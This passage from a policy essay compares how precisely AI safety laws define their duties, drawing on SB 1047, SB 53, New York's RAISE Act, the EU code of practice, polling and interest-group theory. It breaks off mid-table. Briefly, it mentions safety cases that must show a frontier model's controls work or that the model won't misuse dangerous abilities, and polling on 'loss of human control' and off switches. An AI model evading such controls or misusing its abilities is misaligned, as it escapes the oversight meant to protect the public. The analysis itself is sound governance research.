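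Unions overcome the difficulty of organizing a large group partly by offering members other benefits, such as training and legal help. Their political influence is a by-product. Because members join for those benefits, a union may put a likely loss of jobs ahead of an unlikely disaster. In a June survey by Pew Research Center (2026), 71 percent of Americans expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 64 percent in 2024.

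Safety organisations can take up dangers that have no victims yet, but the people they speak for don't choose them. Fathom, an AI governance non-profit, is funded by philanthropists and takes no money from AI companies, according to its report *AI Governance*. This protects it from one conflict of interest, but it still depends on its donors' priorities, which may differ from the public's. The same report lists child safety, corporate accountability and verifiable technical requirements as Americans' main priorities for AI.

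### Groups that profit from safety

If affected parties can't organise, legislators may be able to build up a group that gains from protecting them. Wansley argues that this can succeed where direct regulation fails. A powerful industry can usually block a rule that would cost it money now, but it may not stop a subsidy or insurance requirement that creates a future opponent. This is because the industry's managers may have left by the time the opponent is a threat, the industry may have little influence in some states, and people fight harder against a loss than against a rival's gain.

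His main example is California, which began subsidising renewable energy in the late 1970s and passed a broad climate law in 2006. In 2010 two Texas oil companies were the main funders of a ballot measure that would have reversed the law. Pacific Gas and Electric, a large utility that had invested heavily in renewable energy, paid to oppose the measure, and several business groups that usually fought environmental rules stayed out of the campaign. The measure lost by more than 20 percentage points. Voters' views may explain much of that margin, but the subsidies had at least given some companies a reason to defend the law.

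AI auditors could become a similar group. A statute requiring outside audits would give them customers and a reason to defend it. They would probably want precise terms on who must buy an audit and how often. They might prefer vague terms on what counts as safe, because their judgement would then be worth more.

But auditors have reasons not to push too hard for strict rules. Wansley warns that firms selling safety products may avoid lobbying for strict rules if doing so would annoy their customers. If only five developers need audits, an auditor that offends one loses a fifth of its market. Auditors would also gain from rules that require more audits, even if another safeguard would reduce the danger more cheaply. Corn growers and ethanol producers were in a similar position when they won rules that put more ethanol in petrol but did little for the environment.

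Insurers campaigned for mandatory air bags over the car makers' opposition and went to court when the Reagan administration withdrew the rule. Air bags reduced the severe injuries that led to unpredictable jury awards and shifted some losses from bodily injury to property damage, which insurers find easier to price. An AI insurer might likewise want exact terms because they make losses easier to price, so its support for them would be little evidence of what victims want.

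An insurer would also care only about the losses it covers. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and a developer's policy pays at most $1 billion. A safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster from 2 to 1 percent saves society $1 billion on average but saves the insurer only $10 million, so the insurer has little reason to spend much lobbying for it. Wansley adds that insurers also lobby for narrower coverage and more freedom to deny claims. He therefore recommends expanding what insurance covers and who has it, rather than just making insurers richer.

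Lawyers who represent victims would instead want broad liability and unlimited damages. When an insurer asks a legislator for exact terms and a victims' lawyer asks for open ones, their requests may reflect how each makes money more than the public's attitude to risk.

### What the public tells pollsters

Surveys reach people whom no organisation represents, and they find strong support for AI regulation. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. They asked how much people agreed "that AI requires regulation", and average agreement was clearly above the midpoint of the scale in every country.

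They also asked people to choose between pairs of imaginary proposals that varied in three ways: whether the aim was safety or innovation, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Proposals aimed at safety did 12 percentage points better than those aimed at innovation, about four times the effect of either other feature. Respondents with high incomes, high levels of education and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly. Such people are probably overrepresented among those who write laws and lead organisations, so they may understate how much safety the wider public wants.

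American surveys ask about more specific measures. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026) gives the wording of a June survey of 1,007 likely voters. For *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation showed 1,202 adults arguments for and against each proposal before asking for their views.

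| Survey | What people could choose or support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | The government "would set clear safety standards" and check compliance, or companies would write and check their own | 62% to 24% |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory "safety measures and security standards", or no regulation of AI systems themselves | 78% to 8% |
| AI Policy Institute | The same mandatory measures, or a temporary ban on more powerful systems | 66% to 21% |
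| Verasight | Review by "independent, third-party evaluators before deployment" | 89% support |
| Program for Public Consultation | A government test before anyone uses AI for decisions such as hiring or lending | 79% in favour |

The word "clear" in the first row comes closest to a mention of precision. But that option also put the government in charge and required it to check the companies, so respondents may have chosen it for either of those reasons. The second row is little evidence that respondents want precise terms, because the option named two dangers, bioweapons and loss of human control, without specifying what companies had to do about them.

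Even wording that sounds exact can be vague. In the same survey, 86 percent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the question didn't specify a mechanism. An off switch could mean controls on computer chips, a way to cut off users' access to a model, or cutting the power to a data centre.

Survey answers also depend on the alternatives offered. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, claims that American voters support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". In the AI Policy Institute's survey, respondents preferred a ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safeguards to a ban by a wide margin. In an Australian campaign report by Minderoo (2026), most people preferred a balanced approach, but 69 percent chose strict rules when the only alternative was minimal ones.

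Mentioning a trade-off can also change people's answers. *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that support for international cooperation in Fathom's survey fell from 47 to 34 percent when the question mentioned that the United States would have to give up some control. The same survey found 40 percent of Americans excited about AI and 23 percent concerned. Pew, which asked about "the increased use of artificial intelligence" in daily life, found that 9 percent were more excited than concerned and 52 percent were more concerned than excited. Differences this large make it risky to infer what people think about precise terms from questions about something else.

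None of these surveys seems to have asked people to choose between precise and open-ended duties of equal strictness. Researchers could describe one law that lists five required tests and another that requires "all reasonable precautions", and tell respondents that experts expect both to leave the same risk. They could then tell half the respondents that the regulator has enough staff and money to take companies to court, and the other half that it doesn't. If support for the open-ended law were much lower in the second group, the public would probably be more worried about weak enforcement than about legal uncertainty.

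## What parties asked for in AI safety laws

Pollsters haven't asked people to choose between open and precise wording, but lobbyists and legislators make that choice when they argue over bills. In California in 2024, companies and investors complained that an AI bill was vague, while the safety groups that sponsored it defended a broad duty of care. Under the risk-bearing view, we would expect almost the opposite. Groups that speak for the public would ask for exact safety duties in recent AI laws, and the largest developers wouldn't care much how precise the duties were.

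Complaints that a bill is vague are weak evidence, because a company can make them whatever its reason for opposing the bill. The amendments it requests are better evidence, because they show what it would accept instead.

### Who decides what developers must do

Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 1047 in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and a year later he signed Wiener's narrower SB 53. New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and have since rewritten much of it. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The table compares these measures with the duties the European Union's AI Act places on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models.

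Like New York's amended law, SB 53 requires large developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. This duty is self-written, rather than open-ended or precise. The developer decides what the framework contains after the law is enacted, but outsiders can read most of it before the developer acts.

| Element | SB 1047 (August 2024) | SB 53 (final) | RAISE Act (amended) | EU AI Act |
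|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Precise: over 10^26 operations costing over $100 million | Precise: over 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Precise: follows California | Partly open: presumption from 10^25 operations, plus other criteria |
| What triggers it | Mostly precise: training, release, incidents | Mostly precise: release, incidents | Mostly precise: release, incidents | Partly open: systemic risk, serious incidents |
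| What conduct it requires | Open: "reasonable care" | Self-written | Self-written, and an agency may add rules | Open: assess and mitigate systemic risks |
| How a developer proves compliance | Precise about documents and audits, open about when safeguards suffice | Precise about documents | Precise about documents and filings | Mixed: follow a code of practice or show compliance another way |
| What the penalty is | Precise ceiling: 10% of computing cost, then 30% | Precise ceiling: $1 million | Precise ceiling: $1 million, then $3 million | Precise ceiling: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

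All four state the maximum fine in numbers and mostly use numbers to define coverage too, but they leave a court, an agency or the developer to decide on the safeguards. The cost explanation predicts this, because legislators can choose a fine far more easily than they can work out how to make a new technology safe. The competition theory explains it less well, because rival groups that block exact terms should have blocked exact fines too.

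A precise rule for fines can still produce very different maximums for different models. For a model that cost $100 million to train, California's SB 1047 would have allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same ceilings as in the first text of New York's RAISE Act. For a model that cost $1 billion, SB 1047's ceilings would have been ten times higher, while the RAISE Act's would have stayed the same.

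### How SB 1047 changed

An early draft of SB 1047, analysed by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any others likely to perform as well on common benchmarks. A developer could avoid most of the duties by determining that it could "reasonably exclude" dangerous capabilities.

By June 2024 Wiener had replaced the performance test with a cost threshold of $100 million. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) then proposed removing the exemption, which developers had to claim before training a model. The California Chamber of Commerce had pointed out that developers couldn't yet test whether the model was dangerous at that stage. Clearer wording wouldn't have solved this problem, because the condition was impossible to meet.

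The committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the computing power in the threshold. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm, cited an estimate that training computation was growing 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, the leading models would reach the threshold in about 1.6 years:

log(10) ÷ log(4.1) ≈ 1.63

A threshold that covered no models in mid-2024 could therefore cover all the leading ones by early 2026. In response, the committee let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change the computing threshold from 2027 onwards, but not the $100 million threshold.

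In August Wiener amended the bill again.

| Element | June 2024 | August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Conduct | "Reasonable assurance" that the model poses no unreasonable risk of critical harm | "Reasonable care", with factors for judging it |
| Testing | The developer specifies tests before training | The developer records tests before release |
| Proof | A certificate, under penalty of perjury, to the new division | A statement to the Attorney General, without new criminal liability |
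| Penalty | Possible without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
| Regulator | The new Frontier Model Division | An existing state agency |

In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Calvin explains why the bill's duty changed from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". He was a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's three sponsors. He writes that models can behave in unexpected ways and that developers can't foresee every harm. "Reasonable care" is also the usual duty in tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries.

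Suppose a developer runs every test that experts know of, and its model later helps someone attack a power grid in a way nobody foresaw. Under the June wording, a court might ask whether the developer's safety plan had really provided reasonable assurance. Under the August wording, it would ask whether a careful developer would have done more, which is a more lenient standard and one that judges have far more practice applying. Kaplow's test for precision is how much guidance people have in advance, so "reasonable care" is probably the more precise phrase, even though courts had little experience applying it to advanced AI.

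The safety groups accepted a weaker duty and got another open-ended phrase in return, not the list of safeguards that the risk-bearing view predicts. The competition theory fits this case better, because both sides were organised, the central duty stayed open-ended, and the bill then failed.

Newsom's reasons for the veto fit the theory less well. In his message, quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he criticized one of the bill's most precise parts, its test based on a model's size and cost. He argued that the test would impose strict duties on large models doing basic tasks while missing small models that might be just as dangerous. He wanted a law that could adapt as evidence about AI improved.

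### Complaints about vagueness

The clearest request for precision came from Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), three organisations that support openly available software and AI models. They asked Wiener to define "reasonable assurance" further, because the bill specified only that the phrase didn't mean full or practical certainty. They wanted developers and academics to help write the new definition.

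Their other main concern was that the original developer has little control over an open model once anyone can download and modify it. A better definition wouldn't have addressed this. They compared the developer's duty to asking the maker of a word processor to promise that nobody would ever use it to write a ransom note. They were objecting to how strict the duty was, and the objection would apply even more strongly to an exact duty to prevent all misuse.

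Andreessen Horowitz's letter made seven main objections to the bill, one of which was that it was "troublingly vague". The others concerned criminal penalties, new liability, shutdown requirements, the treatment of open models, the effect on California's economy and the bill's exact numerical thresholds, which the firm called arbitrary. The firm also argued that existing criminal law already covered the worst harms, so it would probably have opposed a precise version of the bill too.

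Andreessen Horowitz has invested in nearly 100 AI companies, and one strict reading of "reasonable assurance" could hurt many of them at once. This may be why vagueness troubled the firm, even though an investor with so many companies ought to be among the parties least troubled by it. The firm may also have worried about the companies' legal bills.

One of its arguments is about how vagueness can make a law work badly. The June draft required company officers to certify their models' risks under penalty of perjury. An officer might be prosecuted for leaving out a real danger but faced no comparable penalty for including a far-fetched one. Lawyers would therefore tell officers to list everything, which would make it harder for regulators to identify the dangers that mattered. Removing the perjury penalty in August weakened the incentive to over-report.

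The firm's argument about the threshold was less convincing. The firm warned that at least three existing models already exceeded 3 × 10^25 operations, but the bill applied that figure only to fine-tuning (further training) of models it already covered. A new model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations would have fallen well below the main threshold.

NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) gave a better reason to doubt the numbers. The bill required developers to calculate a model's cost from average market prices for cloud computing. Large customers often negotiate their own prices, so a company could know what it had paid and still not know whether the bill covered it.

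Start-ups seem to have complained about vagueness more than the largest companies did. Local News Matters (2024) reports that more than 130 start-up founders and the investor Y Combinator warned that "vague language" in a California AI safety bill could destroy the state's technology industry. Google argued that the bill would make California one of the world's least favourable places to develop AI. The risk-bearing view would predict this difference, but a few phrases chosen by a reporter can't establish that the difference exists.

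Meta fits the pattern less well, because it is a very large, widely owned company that was unhappy about missing detail. According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, the company objected in June that developers would have to meet standards that didn't yet exist, presumably technical standards for testing models. But it also called the duties on open models unrealistic.

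We can infer even less about how precise OpenAI wanted the duties to be from its opposition to SB 1047, because its main argument was that the federal government, rather than California, should regulate the safety of frontier models. In his office's *Senator Wiener Responds to OpenAI Opposition to SB 1047* (2024), Senator Wiener, who was defending his own bill, replied that OpenAI hadn't criticised a single provision.

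House Science Committee Democrats (2024) credited the August amendments with adding "flexibility and clarity", but still objected to the bill's basic design. This suggests that, for these critics at least, vague wording hadn't been the main problem.

### What Anthropic asked for

In a letter of 23 July 2024, Anthropic (2024) gave legislators a long list of specific changes to SB 1047 and promised to support the bill if they made all of them.

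| Request | Effect on precision | Effect on strictness | SB 1047 in August 2024 | SB 53 in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let each company decide what its safety plan contains | More open | More lenient | Partly adopted | Adopted |
| Make the plan's quality a factor in judging "reasonable care" after a catastrophe | Stays open, with some guidance | Stricter for companies with poor plans | Adopted | Not included |
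| Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours | Unchanged | More lenient | Not adopted | Adopted, with 24 hours for imminent danger |
| Treat a company that fine-tunes a model as its developer only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | More precise | More lenient | Adopted as a flat $10 million | No separate threshold |
| Remove contractors from the whistleblower rules | More precise | More lenient | Partly adopted | Adopted |

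Anthropic wanted exact numbers to define the law's coverage and open-ended terms for safeguards. Most of the changes it asked for would also have made the law easier to comply with, so they don't show that the company generally preferred certainty or uncertainty. The main exception was liability, where Anthropic accepted that a developer should share responsibility for a catastrophe if weaknesses in its safety plan had contributed to it.

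Anthropic wanted open terms on safeguards because, it said, nobody yet knew what the right ones were. Its leaders had spent months writing the company's own safety policy and still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product. The company feared that exact rules would lock the industry into poor methods. This is the cost explanation, and it resembles Kotowski and colleagues' argument that a regulator can learn from firms before fixing a requirement.

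In a second letter to Newsom, in August, Anthropic (2024) said prescriptive rules might make more sense once best practices were established, perhaps in as little as two or three years. It gave aircraft and cars as examples of mature industries where such rules often work. The two-year mark was August 2026, so researchers can soon check the claim. If testing methods settle and developers still oppose exact requirements, lack of knowledge will seem less likely to be their real reason.

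Anthropic also cared about who would interpret the open terms. It asked legislators to drop the proposed Frontier Model Division, whose mandate it called "broad yet vague", and to rely mainly on liability after a catastrophe. A court would then decide whether a company's plan had been good enough. Stephenson predicts the opposite, that an industry with narrow, long-term interests will prefer an agency. But his model also offers one possible reason for Anthropic's preference, since he expects courts to appeal more to firms that make large investments they can't undo.

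A simpler reason is that an agency might review every model, whereas a court would rarely have a catastrophe to consider. Suppose a developer releases four models a year. An agency has a 10 percent chance of rejecting the safeguards for each one, and each rejection costs $50 million. The average cost is:

4 × 10% × $50 million = $20 million a year

Now suppose there is a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe that causes $50 billion of damage, and that a court would hold the developer liable for all of it. If the developer can pay only $5 billion, its average liability is $5 million a year, so it prefers the court. If it could pay for all the damage, its average liability would be $50 million a year, and it would prefer the agency. A developer's preference for open terms enforced by courts may therefore depend on being unable to pay for the largest disasters.

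This doesn't show that Anthropic reasoned that way. It also argued that a new agency would lack experience building advanced models, and that companies knew best which safeguards worked. But these arguments would be stronger if developers also had to carry enough insurance to pay for the harm.

Wiener said the August amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). Anthropic judged the amended bill to be about halfway between its own proposal and the original, and thought the benefits probably outweighed the drawbacks. It still worried that auditors would have to measure compliance with "reasonable care", a standard that gave them few specifics to check.

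### Safety groups and unions

The safety groups saw themselves as supporting clear rules. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund told legislators that California needed a "clear and sensible governance framework", and another group of supporters praised the bill's clear standards. It was reasonable to call the thresholds and required documents clear, but not the standard for how safe a model had to be.

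The clearest reversal of the risk-bearing view concerned which harms SB 1047 covered. The June draft listed disasters such as mass casualties from biological weapons and major cyberattacks, then added "other grave harms" of comparable severity. Anthropic asked legislators to remove this vague catch-all. People at risk might well want to keep it, because it could cover a danger that nobody had thought of in 2024. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk has no such catch-all.

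The service workers' union SEIU California supported both SB 1047 and SB 53, and the California Federation of Labor Unions and a council of ironworkers also supported SB 53. The committee's lists show who supported each bill, but not which wording they wanted. Unions also had other reasons to be interested, such as the three of 14 seats that SB 53 gives labour organisations on a body that will plan a public computing centre. The record therefore can't show whether unions asked for exact safety duties, as the risk-bearing view predicts they would.

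### A self-written duty in California

Wiener's second bill, SB 53, dropped the duty of reasonable care. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they handle ten subjects, such as testing for dangerous capabilities and responding to incidents. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, told Bloomberg Law (*California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition*, 2025) that developers would define their own protocols and then have to follow them.

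In July 2025 her committee added outside audits to the bill. By September legislators had removed the audits and weakened several other parts of the bill. They had cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and narrowed the definition of a reportable incident. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) now counts only if it results in death or injury. Illinois's SB 315, from 2026, does require annual audits, starting in 2028.

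Legislators also took away the Attorney General's power to change which developers the law covers. The state's technology department can now only recommend that the legislature make such changes. This counts against the blame-shifting account, because legislators kept a technical and possibly unpopular decision that they could have left to someone else.

SB 53 looks a little like the precise but lenient duty in the earlier filter example. It has exact deadlines, a list of required documents and small fines. But the resident in that example knew that the firm would install a filter. Californians know only that a developer will publish a framework, which might be strict or weak, so the law doesn't necessarily make them more certain about their safety.

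Letting developers write their own duties can also discourage ambitious promises. A developer that hopes to run ten tests but might have time for only eight has a reason to promise eight. It could also promise "appropriate testing", which would make its own framework vague instead of the statute. In its August 2024 letter, Anthropic noted that some companies had been vague about their safety plans. It warned that transparency alone might let companies announce very weak practices and face only public disapproval.

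A year later Anthropic supported SB 53, which relies mainly on transparency and leaves out the liability that Anthropic had called the core of its own proposal. The bill's fines for breaking a published promise partly address Anthropic's earlier concern. In its support letter, which the California Assembly committee quotes, Anthropic praised the bill for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. It also said the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by doing less. A company that already does what a law requires can favour the legal duty without caring much about certainty, since it would have to change little and its rivals might have to change more.

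The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations wrote a letter opposing SB 53 unless legislators amended it. They asked for a "brightline threshold" to show when the law protects an employee who reports a danger, because people might disagree about what counts as a "specific and substantial danger". They also asked for more flexible reporting deadlines and for enforcement to focus on "material" failures. So they wanted precise terms where vague ones might help an employee, but looser terms in the rules a company might break.

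The whistleblower clause is a good test of the risk-bearing view, because an employee who reports her employer can lose her job and can't spread that risk. Although she might be expected to want a clear rule, she may be safer under SB 53's vague standard if the clear rule would cover fewer cases. SB 53 protects her if she has "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger exists, even if she turns out to be wrong. The existing laws that the trade associations pointed to mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and a dangerous decision isn't always illegal.

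Each explanation accounts for part of SB 53. Because knowledge was still poor, the bill leaves developers to write the safeguards, while legislators could easily set deadlines and fines themselves. Organised opposition seems to explain why the duties became weaker between July and September. The risk-bearing view fits the bill's general shape, but there is no evidence in the record that safety groups gave up strictness because they valued certainty. After Newsom's veto, they may have accepted weaker duties because they could not get stricter ones.

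### New York's request for specificity

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but wrote that it lacked "adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she signed on condition that legislators amend it. Legislators introduced the amendments in January and passed them in March, and Hochul signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

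The law's first text required "appropriate safeguards" against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. When asked to be more specific, legislators replaced this duty with a requirement that developers write their own frameworks, as in California, instead of listing the safeguards. The resulting law is more specific about what a developer must publish, but not about how safe its model must be. It is also more lenient, partly because the maximum fines fell by 90%.

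MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that much of the new text came from California's SB 53, including its definition of the models covered. Copying this text saved New York work, much as the Secretary of Labor saved work in 1971 by borrowing an existing benzene limit. It also helps developers, who can use much of the same framework in both states. This fits the cost explanation well, but doesn't explain why New York kept its own 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

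Unlike California, New York gives its Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The final law's requirements may therefore be harder to predict than its text suggests, because the department might make developers publish more next year. The governor chooses the department's head, so this delegation fits the research Postell summarised, in which legislators delegate more to officials they trust. The department already has detailed cybersecurity rules for banks and insurers, and it may write equally detailed ones for AI.

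Developers did get some flexibility for models that an unconnected third party has modified. If such a model is involved in an incident, the developer's report may explain what the developer doesn't know, according to Hochul's approval memo, excerpted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's trade associations had gone further, asking for no duties at all for models that others had substantially modified.

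From January 2027, developers will have to publish their risk documents, report incidents and file disclosures with the state, according to Davis Polk. The largest developers have the most duties.

### Europe's code of practice

European legislators left partly open both what their law covers and what it requires. Besides the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission can consider how many users a model has, the size of its training data and other measures. A panel of scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous models below the threshold. California's expert working group, which Newsom set up after his veto, cited this arrangement as a way to keep a law up to date.

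In the 2023 negotiations over the EU AI Act, the governments of France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules for the most general models. France and Germany each had a prominent AI developer. The final act sets binding duties, but they are broad, and a code of practice provides much of the detail. Independent experts wrote the code after consulting developers, academics and civil society groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025.

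Under the code's safety chapter, each provider writes its own framework and decides which levels of risk it will accept. The chapter is more detailed than the act but still leaves providers to set some of the rules themselves. Signing the code is voluntary. Providers that sign can use it to show that they comply with the act, and those that refuse have to show this some other way.

A company that cared mainly about legal certainty had good reason to sign the code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did. Meta refused, complaining that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the act. But refusing left Meta with the act's much broader wording and no agreed way to show that it had complied, so the complaint that the code demanded too much explains its choice better than the complaint about uncertainty.

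The code also has chapters on copyright and transparency, so a company that refuses to sign doesn't necessarily object to the safety duties. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter.

The European approach fits the cost explanation, because legislators postponed the technical decisions until experts and developers could help make them. It also gives developers a chance to influence the requirements. If the few companies that can build the most advanced models all say that a safeguard is impractical, the experts may have no independent way to check that claim.

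### The push for a single national law

Developers have also asked for one federal law, which is separate from asking for precise duties. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic called federal regulation the ideal but didn't want to wait for it. OpenAI had cited the same preference as a reason to oppose SB 1047.

Some opponents of state regulation have tried to block state AI laws before Congress agrees on a replacement. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the law firm Cooley still described states as leading US regulation of frontier AI, with no federal legislation in place.

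If Congress blocked state laws without replacing them, developers would know that those laws required nothing of them, but nobody worried about AI disasters would choose this option for its precision. SB 53 has a less drastic way to reduce conflicts between state and federal duties. Like New York's law, it includes a safe harbour for incident reports, which lets developers report under a federal scheme instead if that scheme is at least as strict as the state's own.

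## How to choose the precision of an AI safety duty

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union set numerical maximum fines but let others choose most of the safeguards. Someone drafting a new law has to decide whether to do the same, and the right answer may differ from one element of the duty to another.

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) offer a method for deciding how specific each safety practice should be in legislation, agency regulations and voluntary technical standards. Their "principles" are close to open-ended duties, though they expect the developer to interpret a principle first and a regulator to check the result. Their "rules" are close to precise duties.

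### Two sets of questions

Four factors limit how specific a requirement should be: how well experts understand the risk, whether it is clear what behaviour would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how closely the developers' interests match the public's.

To decide who should supply the detail, lawmakers can also ask who has the expertise and information, who can update the requirement quickly, whose incentives match the law's purpose, and whether a higher body can oversee the lower one. If AI companies dominate a standards body, for example, a regulator should keep more of the drafting for itself.

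Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine practices that the British government listed in 2023. One is testing models for dangerous abilities. They would keep this requirement abstract even in technical standards, because the science is new and results depend heavily on how testers run the test. A model may fail a task until someone gives it better instructions, tools or a little more training. The developer's own staff usually know best which methods work on their model, so testers who follow an official list of procedures could miss abilities that the staff would find.

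Reporting information about a model is another of the nine, and they favour specific requirements for it. Regulators already know roughly what to ask for, and many developers publish "model cards", which summarise a model and its test results. Developers also have a reason to withhold information, since it may help competitors. Agencies routinely collect information from companies, so they can write these requirements themselves instead of leaving them to a standards body.

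The difference fits the cost explanation, and SB 53 similarly sets exact filing duties but lets developers write their own safeguards. But answering the questions doesn't always settle how precise a duty should be. If developers' interests differ from the public's, legislators may want rules because they can't trust developers to interpret principles, but they may also want principles because developers could exploit gaps in the rules. Schuett and colleagues accept both arguments, and cite Volkswagen's diesel emissions scandal as an example of a company gaming a rule.

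Schuett and colleagues' examples of rules can also be quite vague. One would require developers to evaluate a model "for dangerous model capabilities" before release, without specifying the tests or the result that should stop the release. None of the eight questions is about how well the people at risk can bear uncertainty. They discuss legal certainty mainly as something that helps companies comply and invest.

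### Principles first, rules later

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles because a regulator can judge a company's safeguards more easily than design them. Under principles, developers can improve their methods without waiting for a new regulation. The regulator can turn more of the principles into rules as good practice becomes clearer and her staff gain experience.

This plan depends on close supervision. Schuett and colleagues want regulators to have investigative powers and enough expertise to correct a developer's choices. They suggest that some officials might work permanently in developers' offices. They also want independent groups to test models and check whether developers follow their own policies.

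American nuclear regulators moved in the opposite direction. They began with detailed rules, which failed to prevent the Three Mile Island accident and came to seem too burdensome, and from the 1990s they relied more on principles. Schuett and colleagues point out that the government started with more nuclear expertise than industry because the military had developed the technology. AI companies, by contrast, have had more expertise than the government from the start.

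Their recommendation rests on seven assumptions, one of which is that frontier developers can handle regulatory uncertainty because there are few of them and they are worth billions. This assumption resembles the risk-bearing view's claim about firms but is weaker, since a company can survive uncertainty and still lose money because of it, like the feedlot that faced targeted enforcement.

Since 2024, legislators have adopted the flexible duties in this approach faster than the supervision. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that twelve companies had published safety policies by December 2025, and that such policies informed binding rules in the EU, California and New York. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the state's expert working group called its approach "trust but verify", but legislators removed the requirement for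 outside audits from SB 53 before passing it.

*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) cites Schuett and colleagues and recommends principles for Britain too, with a regulator that can adapt them as the technology changes. It notes disagreement about which body that regulator should be. Britain's AI safety institute has relevant expertise, but developers might cooperate less with its research if it could also punish them.

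### When a safety case is better than a rule

A regulator who starts with principles needs a way to judge whether a developer has done enough. One option is a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains that industries such as energy and transport turned to safety cases after accidents between the 1960s and 1980s, when critics argued that design rules didn't make companies examine the safety of a whole system.

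Their sketch of an AI safety case sets an objective: the chance that the system causes an event killing at least 1,000 people must stay below one in ten million a year. The number is exact, but nobody could check it by waiting. Even 95 percent confidence would require about 30 million years without such an event:

3 ÷ 0.0000001 = 30,000,000

The developer must therefore argue indirectly. It might show that the model can't do certain dangerous things, such as help an amateur make a biological weapon. Once models can do them, the developer has to show instead that its controls work or that the model won't misuse its abilities. Buhl and colleagues warn that researchers don't yet have well-established methods for supporting either claim.

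They give six conditions under which a safety case is preferable to precise rules.

| Condition | Why it favours a safety case |
|---|---|
| Experts don't know which exact actions reduce the risk enough | A rule might require too little, or things that don't help |
| Rules are hard to change | Outdated practices would stay in the law |
| Developers know much more than regulators | Developers can find suitable safeguards more cheaply |
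| The activity is very risky | The extra cost of compliance is more likely to be worthwhile |
| The law covers few developers | Regulators can review each case properly |
| Those developers can bear the cost and legal uncertainty | Compliance is less likely to ruin them |

Buhl and colleagues think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI, though they are unsure whether the number of developers will stay small. Three of the paper's five authors also worked on *From Principles to Rules*, so the two papers aren't independent support for the same conclusion. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that there is little empirical evidence on whether safety cases work, and that critics think safety cases create false confidence.

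The people affected by an AI system have a large stake in what happens when the developer's argument for its safety is weak. Buhl and colleagues treat a system as unsafe until the developer makes a convincing case. As with pesticides, this protects the public when safety is in doubt only if a regulator must approve the case before release. Residents could read a rule, but they may be unable to check a long, technical and partly secret argument.

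Europe has since adopted a similar approach in its 2025 code of practice, under which developers that sign must explain to the European Commission's AI Office why they consider a model's systemic risks acceptable. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could go further and combine the two methods, by learning from safety cases for the newest models and then writing precise rules for later models of similar ability.

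### One duty in three drafts

Suppose legislators want to prevent AI models from causing catastrophic harm. They could write the duty in at least three ways:

- Reasonable care: a developer must take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm.
- Named test: a developer must not release a model that scores above 50 percent on a named test unless it uses a listed safeguard.
- Safe harbour: the duty of reasonable care applies, but the law treats a developer as having met it if the developer follows an approved technical standard, which an agency reviews every year.

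| | Reasonable care | Named test | Safe harbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversified firm | Can wait for rulings, but one ruling may affect many products | Can easily afford the test, but can't substitute a better safeguard | Gains certainty and can send staff to help write the technical standard |
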